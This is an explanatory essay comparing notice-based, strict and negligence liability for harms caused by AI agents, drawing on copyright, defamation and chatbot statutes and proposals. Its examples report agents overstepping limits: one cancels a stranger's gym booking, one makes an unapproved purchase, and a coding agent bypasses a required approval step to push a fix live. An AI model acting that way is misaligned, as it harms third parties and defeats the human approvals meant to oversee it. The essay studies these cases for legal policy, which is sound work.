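# Notice-Based Liability for Harm Done by AI Agents

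## What notice-based liability is and why AI agents raise the question

Under notice-based liability, a company has to pay for harm only if someone tells it about the harm, it fails to act in time, and the harm continues or recurs. The rule developed for businesses that carry or store what other people make. A website that hosts millions of videos cannot check each upload, so the law lets it wait for a complaint, and its liability then depends on how it responds. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, with limited human direction. They raise the question of whether the same rule should cover the companies that build and run them. When an agent harms somebody, those companies may not have intended the act or known about it, and to that extent they resemble the video site. Under the two main alternatives, strict liability and negligence,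 a company can also be liable for harm that occurs before any notice.

### A lost place on a gym waitlist

An Australian case from August 2026 shows the rules at work. It is much less serious than that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it is easy to follow. Andrew Bird, head of AI at a software company, had an agent book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars and email for its owner, and the model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude. According to KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026), the agent found that the booking software did not enforce its own limits and reserved classes weeks beyond the permitted window. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The software did not stop customers from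 cancelling each other's reservations, and the agent cancelled that of the person in first place. Bird moved up to third but never got into the class. When he asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

Bird had asked whether something was possible. He had not asked for anyone's removal, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, made the same point in an advisory the day after the story broke. (The story rests largely on Bird's own account, and some readers distrusted it because his employer sells AI products.)

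Suppose the person who lost first place wanted compensation. A court might well refuse to award money for a lost place in a queue, but the same sequence of events could have made someone lose a hospital appointment. Several parties might have to pay. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the model or agent. Anthropic, which supplied the model, and the OpenClaw project, which supplied the software around it, are both candidates here. A deployer is a business that configures an agent and puts it to work, as a travel company might for its customers. The user is the individual who gives the agent a task. Bird was the user, and because he had set the agent up himself, there was no separate deployer.

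The other gym customer is a third-party victim, someone who never dealt with the agent or agreed to its maker's terms. Companies in an AI supply chain mostly divide risk among themselves by contract. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, attributes this view to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group that published a statement on AI harms under English law in July 2026. The gym customer has no contract with Anthropic or OpenClaw, so they must rely on tort, the general law of civil wrongs.

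Strict liability, familiar from product law, makes a company pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts hearing a product claim usually do not ask how much care the manufacturer took, as Gabison and Xian explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). The victim normally still has to prove that the product was defective. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, though *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a "defect" will be hard to prove in complex systems that adapt. If an agent cancelled strangers' bookings and a court found it defective, the developer's careful testing would be no defence.

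Negligence makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused foreseeable harm. The gym customer would have to show that somebody was careless. He could point to the booking company, which left the hole open, to Bird, who let the agent act at its own discretion, or to the developers, who let it interfere with another person's reservation without asking Bird first. The developers' conduct would fall short of the standard of care that *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes, under which an agent should describe its plan and get approval before any action that is irreversible or affects a third party.

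Under notice-based liability, this customer gets no compensation. The cancellation is a first harm, because no one had warned the developers that their agent would cancel strangers' reservations. But if someone reports the incident to a developer, the developer does nothing, and the same agent cancels another stranger's reservation a month later, the developer pays for the second cancellation.

In the gym case, Bird had the agent draft an email about the flaw, and this notice went to the company behind the booking software. That company could fix its own product but could not stop the agent from trying something similar on a restaurant or a clinic. The developers on the AI side heard from journalists. Anthropic did not reply to reporters' requests for comment, and Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the case "pretty fun". A notice rule has to specify in advance whether a reporter's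 question counts as notice.

### The parts of a notice rule

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act is the most detailed example of notice-based liability. Congress added it in 1998, through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to deal with internet users who copy other people's work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure.

Only the copyright owner, or someone acting with the owner's authority, may give notice, so a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually cannot. It is harder to decide who should be able to give notice about an agent. Any sensible rule would accept a complaint from the gym customer, but that customer may have seen only that a booking had vanished, with no reason to suspect an AI. Users or security researchers are more likely to understand such an incident, so a rule must specify whether their reports count.

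The notice goes to a contact person whose details the provider has posted on its site and filed with the Copyright Office. A host that does not name a contact gets no protection. The notice must identify the work and the infringing material, with enough information for the provider to find the material, often a web address. It also needs the sender's signature and contact details, a statement of good faith and, under penalty of perjury, a statement that the sender has authority to act. Under the statutory text on govinfo, a seriously incomplete notice does not count as giving the provider knowledge. But if the notice at least identifies the work, the material and the sender, the provider can treat it as ineffective because of other gaps only after trying to help the sender fix them. An AI agent's action has no web address. The nearest equivalent would be an account, a time and a record of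 what the agent did, and much of that is in logs that the victim cannot see.

Section 512 requires the recipient of a notice to act "expeditiously" but sets no fixed deadline, and the Copyright Office expects larger providers to move faster than small ones. The Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images published without the subject's consent, gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

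The required response differs too. A copyright host must remove the material or disable access to it, and must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. An intimate-image platform must remove the reported image and its duplicates. Removing duplicates is a limited form of stay-down, a duty to prevent the same harm from recurring. For an AI agent, a useful response would consist almost entirely of stay-down, because there is seldom anything left to take down.

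Under section 512, the host tells the uploader about the removal, and the uploader may send a counter-notice swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The host must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days unless whoever sent the original notice goes to court. Anyone who knowingly lies about infringement in a notice, or about a mistake in a counter-notice, owes damages to anyone the lie harms. A rule for agents would need similar safeguards, because otherwise a competitor could shut down a deployer's service with a false report.

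A company can learn of a problem without receiving a notice. Actual knowledge is what the company knew, whether from an outside notice or from its own monitoring. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the company as knowing because a reasonable company would have found out. Section 512 is somewhere between the two. A host must act once it is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", even if nobody has complained, but it has no duty to look for infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* notes. The choice of standard may matter more for agents, because a developer or deployer can hold detailed logs of what the agents did. The company is safer leaving those logs unread if only actual knowledge counts, but a constructive knowledge standard removes that protection and brings the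 rule close to negligence.

### Safe harbour and notice duty

Section 512 and the Take It Down Act have quite different consequences for a company that ignores a valid notice, and most confusion about notice-based liability comes from treating them as the same.

Section 512 is a safe harbour, which means it protects a company that meets certain conditions from liability it might otherwise face, but creates no liability itself. The Copyright Office tells the public that a provider is "never obligated to comply with a takedown notice". A provider owes no damages for its users' infringement if it complies with the notice and meets the other conditions. If it ignores the notice, it loses this protection, but the copyright owner must still sue and win under the ordinary rules of secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's wrong. Cox v. Sony, the record labels' suit against an internet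 provider, was about whether the provider was secondarily liable.

The Take It Down Act imposes a notice duty, meaning a legal duty to act on a notice, where ignoring the notice is itself the breach. A platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* advises clients that one complaint is enough to prove a violation if it shows a valid request and an image still online. Nobody has to prove that the platform was responsible for the image under some other law.

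If courts would hold a developer strictly liable for what its AI agents do, a safe harbour would greatly reduce what the developer owes, because it would stop paying for first harms. If courts would rarely hold the developer liable, a safe harbour would do almost nothing, since a company has little reason to earn protection from lawsuits it expects to win. A notice duty would add an obligation in either case and leave the existing rule for first harms in place. So a person who favours "notice-based liability" for agents may want developers to owe less than they do now, or more. In the strict sense, the term means liability that begins only at notice. That happens either when a safe harbour removes liability that would otherwise exist for first harms, or when a notice duty is the only liability there is.

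Existing law seems to give victims fairly limited protection. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, which leaves victims to prove negligence. In Whittaker's summary, the UK taskforce concludes that under English law the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for unforeseeable uses. A notice could change that without a new statute, because it is hard to call a use unforeseeable once someone has reported it.

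The notice model comes from three bodies of law. Under copyright law, a host does not have to pay for its users' infringing uploads if it removes them when the owner complains. Under defamation law, a bookseller or newsstand has long been liable for a libel in what it sells only if it knows, or has reason to know, about it. Under scam law, companies whose services fraudsters use, such as phone carriers and payment firms, can be liable if they keep providing those services after learning of the fraud.

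### Where agents strain the analogy

In all of these settings a person does the wrong and a company provides the means. Section 512 protects hosts for material they store "at the direction of a user", but agents do more than store material. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes them as actors, where earlier AI systems were tools, because they plan and carry out tasks themselves. No human chose to cancel the gym customer's booking. This makes the developer look more responsible, but it also leaves a gap in the legal theory. Secondary liability needs a primary wrongdoer, and an agent cannot be one. The UK taskforce's position is that AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's. If the user did nothing wrong either, there may be no wrong for the company to be secondarily liable for. Takedown is also a poor fit as a remedy.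 Deleting a pirated film ends the infringement on that site, but by the time Bird objected, the agent had already cancelled the booking and could not reverse it.

A hosted file also stays the same from one day to the next. Gabison and Xian list instability among the traits of agents that run on language models, because the same prompt, or a paraphrase of it, can produce different behaviour on different trials. A developer could receive a perfect notice about the gym incident, rerun Bird's request ten times and get ten refusals. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top labs "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". It is unclear how rare the behaviour must become before the developer has "acted" on a notice, a question that did not arise under the takedown statutes.

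Speed is another concern. Kolt expects agents to be costly to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale, and a developer can run any number of copies of one trained system. *Acting with AI* observes that a single permission prompt at set-up does little once long-lived agents like OpenClaw are running, because they wake on a schedule and act across several channels. A 48-hour deadline is quick for a platform's staff reviewing a photograph, but a faulty agent could repeat its mistake across thousands of accounts in that time. Under a rule with the same deadline, the company would owe nothing for the harm done in those 48 hours.

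Finally, whoever hosts a file can delete it, but control over an agent is usually split. Gabison and Xian found that firms selling agents largely build them on other companies' models. In the gym case, Anthropic could have trained the model to refuse, OpenClaw could have required confirmation, Bird could have cut off the agent's access, and the booking company could have repaired its software. A notice to one does not inform the others, and each can say that someone else should fix the problem. Steinberger responded that this "can be done with any harness, not just OpenClaw", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. Kolt suggests allocating liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Those may be different companies, and if the model is open, meaning anyone can download and run it, the original developer may have no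 way to act on a notice.

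## The case for liability after notice

The argument for notice-based liability begins with how little a company can know in advance. Customers give a general-purpose AI system tasks that nobody at the company has imagined, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes AI as producing outcomes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a good example. A coding agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. Whoever set up the approval step had foreseen the risk of unapproved changes, but the agent found a way around the step and put the fix into the live product.

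A complaint makes it cheaper for a company to prevent further harm. Under the theory of the "least-cost avoider", liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that for AI agents this is often the developer, who controls the design, the training data and the safety protocols. Haykel uses the theory to support shifting the burden of proof onto developers, and does not propose a notice rule. Advocates of a notice rule can extend the theory by arguing that a complaint narrows the company's task. Before anyone complains, the company has to search through an enormous number of possible faults, most of which will never occur. Afterwards it has one fault to repair, and it has the logs and engineers to do so, which the victim usually lacks.

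Notice-based liability would also limit how much a company can owe. The law professor Eugene Volokh describes the worry about open-ended liability in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, a post on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. Once people can sue over an AI system's output, companies have to defend against weak claims as well as strong ones, and juries will sometimes decide wrongly that a safer design was feasible. Insurers may refuse to cover the companies. OpenAI could survive that, but a new competitor might not, and companies would probably limit what their systems write about real people, even when it is accurate. Volokh calls these concerns serious but does not treat them as decisive. Manufacturers in many other industries have raised them too, and courts have generally let injured people sue anyway.

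John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, thinks too little liability is a more reasonable fear than too much. In a reply in Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he points out that someone defamed by a chatbot may have no idea who read the output, which makes it hard to prove any loss. Victims of an agent that spends money could prove their losses fairly easily, because the charge appears on a card statement, so companies that make agents have more reason to expect successful claims.

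Courts might also find the rule easier to apply than negligence, because they would look at a dated message and at what the company did next. In a negligence case, they have to decide what safeguards a reasonable company would have had. The Singapore group could not say where that threshold lies for agents, whose developers leave the detailed decisions to the system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that negligence may be hard to prove against a developer because an agent can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict.

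### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

The most fully developed proposal concerns what chatbots write about people. *Large Libel Models* (Volokh, 2023) starts from American libel law, under which a public official can win only by showing that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. When an AI company designs a chatbot, it is very unlikely to know that the chatbot will falsely accuse a particular person of a crime, but it can find out later.

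Volokh explains how notice works in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, using the case of a man he calls R.R. A chatbot reported a federal prosecution of R.R. that never happened and backed it up with invented press quotations. R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not appear in the publications named and that no record of a prosecution exists. An employee can check the quotations with a database search, and from then on somebody at the company knows that its program is producing a false and defamatory claim.

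The company then adds the claim to a list of claims that the chatbot must not repeat. A filter checks each answer against the list and deletes any listed claim. Engineers write the filter once and add an entry for each new notice, without adjusting the model itself. If the company does not do this fairly promptly and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, Volokh would treat the company as acting with knowledge or recklessness. He compares such a company to a newspaper in a Supreme Court case whose staff had access to tapes that could have cleared the man they were writing about but never listened to them.

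Volokh admits that the filter would block both too much and too little. A model words its answers slightly differently each time, so a filter that looks for R.R.'s name near one quotation would miss some paraphrases of the accusation. It might also delete sentences about him that do not contain the accusation. Volokh finds this tolerable because the law would require only reasonable steps, and he would make the company prove that it could not build a workable filter. He also expects few people to try to get around the filter, since most people who look up R.R. want accurate information. He would not make the company investigate a genuine factual dispute, for example when a chatbot accurately reports a credible source's allegation and the subject denies it.

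Volokh leaves room for other liability alongside notice. A company that blocks the claim after notice would be safe from an accusation of knowing falsehood, but he also discusses letting private individuals argue that it designed the chatbot negligently, which requires no notice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* extends the blocking idea to false statements that could injure people, such as a made-up quotation from a reputable medical source, though the rule would still be about words.

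### Immunity with conditions

A test published by a free-market think tank draws on Volokh's article but gives companies more protection. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute wrote the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) as a guest author. He starts from Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content that other people create. In his view chatbot providers usually qualify, because their models mostly rework material from users and third parties. A provider would lose the shield over a false statement only if all five of these conditions hold:

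1. **Original fabrication.** The statement is a concrete factual allegation with no traceable source. If the model was repeating a person's accusation, the victim should generally sue that person.
2. **No user inducement.** The user did not ask for the accusation or put it in the prompt.
3. **Sufficient notice.** The provider has received the exact prompt and output, an explanation of why the statement is false and defamatory, and enough context to check.
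4. **Actual harm.** The victim can show damage to reputation or finances that is reasonably tied to the statement.
5. **Unreasonable inaction.** The provider did not remove, correct or otherwise mitigate the statement within a reasonable time, given its scale and what was technically feasible.

The first condition identifies cases where the victim has no human accuser to sue. The second stops people from baiting a chatbot into libel and then claiming damages. Purnell wants the notice period because it lets companies correct mistakes and improve their models without going to court, and he thinks suits without notice would invite abuse.

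The fifth condition weakens the claim that notice gives courts a clear question. Purnell accepts that what is reasonable will differ between a small research lab and a service that handles hundreds of millions of queries a day. He also leaves open whether timely action means removing the answer, attaching a correction or changing the model. A court would still have to judge reasonableness, but only of one response to one known fault, which is a narrower task than judging a whole design. Purnell does not specify whether the harm has to come after the notice. If earlier harm counts, a provider that ignores a notice would also have to pay for harm done before the notice, which would give it a stronger reason to respond.

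Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours* (*Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*), would require companies to qualify for protection before anyone complains. They write about copyright, and they too find section 512 a poor fit for systems that produce material instead of storing it. Their "AI harbour" would keep conditional immunity but set different duties for each role in the supply chain. Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from. Developers would curate their training data, watermark outputs and reduce memorization, which is a model's tendency to reproduce what it was trained on. Deployers would filter outputs, handle complaints and have policies for repeat infringers. A new AI Division in the US Copyright Office would certify companies and audit them.

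Under this scheme, handling complaints is one of several duties, and it falls on deployers. A developer could not wait for the first complaint before addressing memorization. This gives companies more reason to take care early than the James Madison Institute's test does, but it also requires a regulator with the technical skill to check their work.

### Few proposals cover what agents do

Hardly anyone has proposed a notice rule for agents' actions. Haykel sorts the policy options for agent harms into ordinary tort liability, immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure, and no-fault compensation, none of which is triggered by notice. The Singapore working group, which had more than 20 members from the legal community, examined a hypothetical agent that departed from its instructions only under negligence and strict liability. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate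 in July 2026, would require consumers' shopping agents to follow their users' instructions. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

The closest example of liability after notice is the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill that is not law. It covers businesses that use a chatbot in place of a human representative, including to take actions, but liability still depends on the chatbot giving wrong information. If a customer receives wrong information and loses money, the business cannot disclaim liability. However, the business owes nothing if, within 30 days of notice, it corrects the information and "substantially or completely" cures the customer's harm. This exception does not extend to bodily harm. The bill excludes developers that license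 their technology to the business.

A notice also mattered in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. Amazon sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, but the agent kept shopping there. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from Amazon's systems, finding "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after the letter, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). An appeals court vacated that order in August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges concluded the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so the claims under anti-hacking law were likely to fail. The judges left contract and tort claims open. The case suggests that a notice to a developer may achieve little where the law treats the user as the person who acted.

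### An agent that keeps making unauthorised purchases

The content proposals can still guide a rule for actions, such as an agent's repeated purchases without permission. None of them includes a rule for this case, so a rule based on them would be an extrapolation, not a published proposal.

Haykel recounts how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs in February 2025. Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment information, but he had never authorised it to buy anything by itself. OpenAI had built in safeguards to stop Operator from taking irreversible actions, such as payments, without express permission, but they failed.

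If Fowler sent OpenAI a notice modelled on the James Madison Institute's third condition, it would state what he told the agent to do, what it bought, from whom, when and at what price, and why the purchase was unauthorised. He could attach the order confirmation. He could not explain why the safeguards failed, and a sensible rule would not require him to, because the company has the records of the session. *Acting with AI* would require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals, permissions and tool use. With those records, an employee could check Fowler's complaint about as easily as R.R.'s.

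The condition about user inducement depends on what the user authorised, which will sometimes be unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Volokh's exemption for genuine disputes suggests that this user's complaint should not count as notice of a fault. A complaint that an agent bought something when it was asked only to compare prices should count.

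It is harder to say what would count as a fix. A refund would satisfy Fowler but would not prevent the next purchase. A table like Volokh's could block purchases of eggs, or from that one grocery, but the agent could still buy milk somewhere else. Blocking all purchases would work, but customers who want a shopping agent would lose it. A better candidate is the approval requirement from *Acting with AI*, which also covers financially material actions. OpenAI believed it already had a similar requirement, so ordinary code outside the model would have to enforce this one, withholding payment until the user has approved the particular item, seller and price.

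Volokh's filter is also outside the model, but he could assume that few users would try to evade it. A company cannot assume the same of an agent, as the Singapore example of the bypassed approval step shows. It would have to check for other ways the agent could reach the money, such as a card saved in a shop account. If it closed those routes, a court could tell fairly easily whether the company had acted on the notice, even though the model behaves differently from one run to the next. In the meantime, the company could switch off purchasing.

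How much the company owes depends largely on how the rule defines "the same fault". If the fault is buying eggs from one grocery, an unauthorised order from a pharmacy counts as a new first harm, and the company owes nothing for it. If the fault is spending money without permission, Fowler's single notice makes the company liable for every later unauthorised purchase by any user's agent, which is close to strict liability. A workable definition would probably fall between these two and identify the fault by the safeguard that failed, in this case confirmation before payment. The least-cost argument supports that definition, since one repair would protect every user.

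### The first-harm objection

Under a pure notice rule, Fowler would pay for the eggs Operator bought. The larger objection is that a company that owes nothing for first harms has less reason to look for faults before anyone reports them. Axios presents the view that liability is useful because it pushes companies to test for risks and build protections before release. Operator's purchase is also a poor example of an unforeseeable harm, since OpenAI had built safeguards against it. Some members of the Singapore group noted more generally that the law usually requires only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. Others suggested that because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, the companies involved might be taken to have accepted that risk.

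New York recently abandoned a similar rule for dogs, popularly called "one free bite". From 2006 to April 2025, according to LawFuel's *New York's Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability*, a bite victim who wanted more than medical costs had to prove that the owner knew or should have known of the animal's vicious propensities. The state's highest court then unanimously overturned the rule on grounds of fairness, according to the law firm Barclay Damon. Owners who knew or should have known of the danger remain strictly liable, and other owners are now liable if they were careless. A notice rule could excuse many more harms by an AI agent than by a dog, because every new kind of fault brings its own first harm and one faulty system may be working for a very large number of people.

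Supporters of notice can best reply by giving up the free bite and keeping the rest of the rule, as the 30-day exception in the New York chatbot bill illustrates. If that exception applied to purchases, OpenAI would escape liability only if it both repaired the fault and refunded Fowler. He would get his $31.43 without a lawsuit, and OpenAI would avoid a trial about its design. Supporters can add that if a harm was unforeseeable, a negligence claim would probably fail too, so a notice rule leaves the victim no worse off. But if the company could have foreseen the harm, the victim may lose a good claim unless negligence liability stays in place alongside the notice rule.

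This reply works well for lost money but badly for losses a company cannot reverse, which may be why the New York drafters left bodily harm out of the exception. It also depends on the victim noticing the harm, since a customer who never reads her card statement won't get a refund or alert the company.

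## The case for strict liability

Under pure strict liability, OpenAI would owe Fowler the cost of the eggs even if it had no notice of the problem, and however good its safeguards were. American law already treats blasting and a few other dangerous activities this way, though product law also requires a defect.

The simplest argument for strict liability is that it compensates the first victim. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, describes strict liability as moving risk from society to "the companies seeking vast revenues". Unlike the gym customer, a developer can spread the cost of accidents across millions of subscriptions, much as British banks spread the cost of refunding customers whom fraudsters have tricked into sending money.

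### What a victim can prove

To win a negligence case, Fowler would have to show what was wrong with the way OpenAI built or tested its payment safeguard, and OpenAI holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls this an impossible burden for victims. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues more mildly that many AI labs disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that it is hard to establish who should be liable.

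A court can sometimes find fault without knowing how an AI system reached its decision. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault from that alone. The case is fairly similar when an agent buys something after its user asked only for prices. The inference is weaker when an agent does something that might have been reasonable, such as booking an expensive hotel.

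Under strict liability, too, the victim must show that an agent caused the harm and identify the company behind it. The gym customer would have needed the booking company's records, or Bird's, to do either.

### How many agents to run

The total harm from agents depends on how safe each one is, how many a company runs, and what it lets them do. Negligence law deals mainly with the first of these. Once a developer has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can double the number of agents, and roughly double those accidents, without increasing its liability. Courts seldom ask whether a careful company should have done less of an activity. A notice rule has the same weakness for first harms.

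A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI applies the standard economic theory that companies overproduce goods that harm outsiders. Suppose an agent earns its developer $5 a year and, with every reasonable safeguard in place, does an average of $8 of harm to strangers. A developer liable only for negligence would release it, because it wouldn't have to pay for that harm. A strictly liable developer would lose $3 a year on each agent, so it would hold the product back, raise the price or restrict the agent to less risky tasks. The difference matters most if care can prevent only some of the harm. Hawthorne raises that possibility in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* as a reason to doubt that negligence is adequate for agents.

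The same example shows how strict liability could deter a useful product. If each agent also brings $5 a year of benefit to people who pay the developer nothing, the total benefit is $10 and the harm is still $8, so society would be better off with the agent. The strictly liable developer would still withdraw it unless the developer could charge for some of that extra benefit. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends negligence partly because it takes better account of the benefits that risky activity brings to others. This objection to strict liability is weaker for a shopping agent, where most of the value goes to the user, who can pay for it, than for a medical research agent, whose benefits may spread much more widely.

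### Finding faults before anyone complains

A strictly liable company saves money whenever it finds and fixes a fault before it hurts someone. Unlike a company under a notice rule, it also has no reason to leave its logs unread, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the fault.

Strict liability gives a company a reason to search for faults but little reason to publish what it finds. Each victim who learns that an agent was responsible could bring a claim, so a developer might repair a fault quietly and hope that nobody traces earlier losses to it. Strict liability would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

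### The CLAIM Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill

The Trump administration has said that it prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful its developer has to be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a larger gap, warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

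An agent may break into a stranger's account even when the user made an innocent request and the developer took reasonable care. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. Treating the developer as the agent's employer does not help the victim, because an employer is liable only when the employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. California's AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence, according to *Acting with AI*, but the victim still needs a valid claim.

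On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would supply one (Targeted News Service). It would make developers liable for harm done by their agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help victims like the gym customer. Taking reasonable care would be no defence, according to Stanciuc, so the draft could cover the case that worries Weil. Stanciuc also describes a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that keeps a fault standard, under which developers would be liable only for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

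The Future of Life Institute's bill, published in July 2026, covers much larger harms. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, drafted it for any state legislature to adopt. It declares the development and release of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Liability begins when a model causes any of these harms:

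- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries can also add up over twelve months and across all of one developer's models, so 100 separate deaths would count. Small financial losses almost certainly would not count, because it would take about 32 million purchases like Fowler's to reach $1 billion, and an unauthorised charge may not be "damage to property".

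Only frontier developers can be sued under the draft bill. It defines them as companies that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run and that develop or control a model capable of catastrophic harm. If several developers contributed to the model, each is liable for the whole sum and can recover a share from the others. The bill exempts independent deployers, software integrators and users, but they remain liable under other laws. So if an agent like Bird's did catastrophic harm, the bill would probably apply to Anthropic but not OpenClaw. The bill would also void any contract that makes a customer cover the developer's liability.

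Under the bill, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that the developer took reasonable care. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that its contribution was too remote, or that the harm fell below the thresholds. For models that anyone can download, the developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

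Illinois legislators have considered a bill, SB 3444, that does nearly the opposite at similar thresholds. It would protect developers from liability if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

The institute has good reason to seek a statute. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting and keeping a tiger, uncommon activities that can put others at great risk even when done carefully. American judges can classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, but they also weigh an activity's value to the community, which helps explain why Ryan Calo doubts they would classify AI that way. A legislature can make that decision for them. The comparison with blasting fits a model that could help someone build a biological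 weapon much better than it fits an agent that books gym classes. Shopping agents are neither rare nor usually capable of great harm, so the argument for covering them has to rest on compensation and activity levels.

### When the company cannot pay

Strict liability cannot take more from a company than it has. Lawfare calls this AI's judgment-proof problem and compares the possible cost of an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure to that of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost it no more than a $100 billion one, so liability gives it no financial reason to make the larger disaster less severe. Most victims of the larger disaster would also go unpaid.

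The institute's bill is vulnerable to this problem because it applies only to very large harms. It should work for a disaster that costs a few billion dollars, which a leading developer might be able to pay, but it adds little when the harm costs more than the developer has.

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's loss, to charge companies for risking a catastrophe before one happens. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Liability for AI Harms* calls this his most provocative idea. When an agent does harm that the company can pay for, and the accident shows that the company also risked a catastrophe it could not pay for, the court would add the expected cost of that catastrophe to the award.

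Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. Since the smaller accident has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening, a court would have to add $1 billion to the award for that accident so that the company bears the full risk in advance.

The logic is sound, but the numbers would be very hard to defend in court. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened, and a small error in the estimate would change the award by hundreds of millions of dollars. Punitive damages also normally require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would have to remove that requirement. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, and this one would be a thousand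 times that compensation. A legislature could relax the conduct requirement but could not simply override the constitutional limit.

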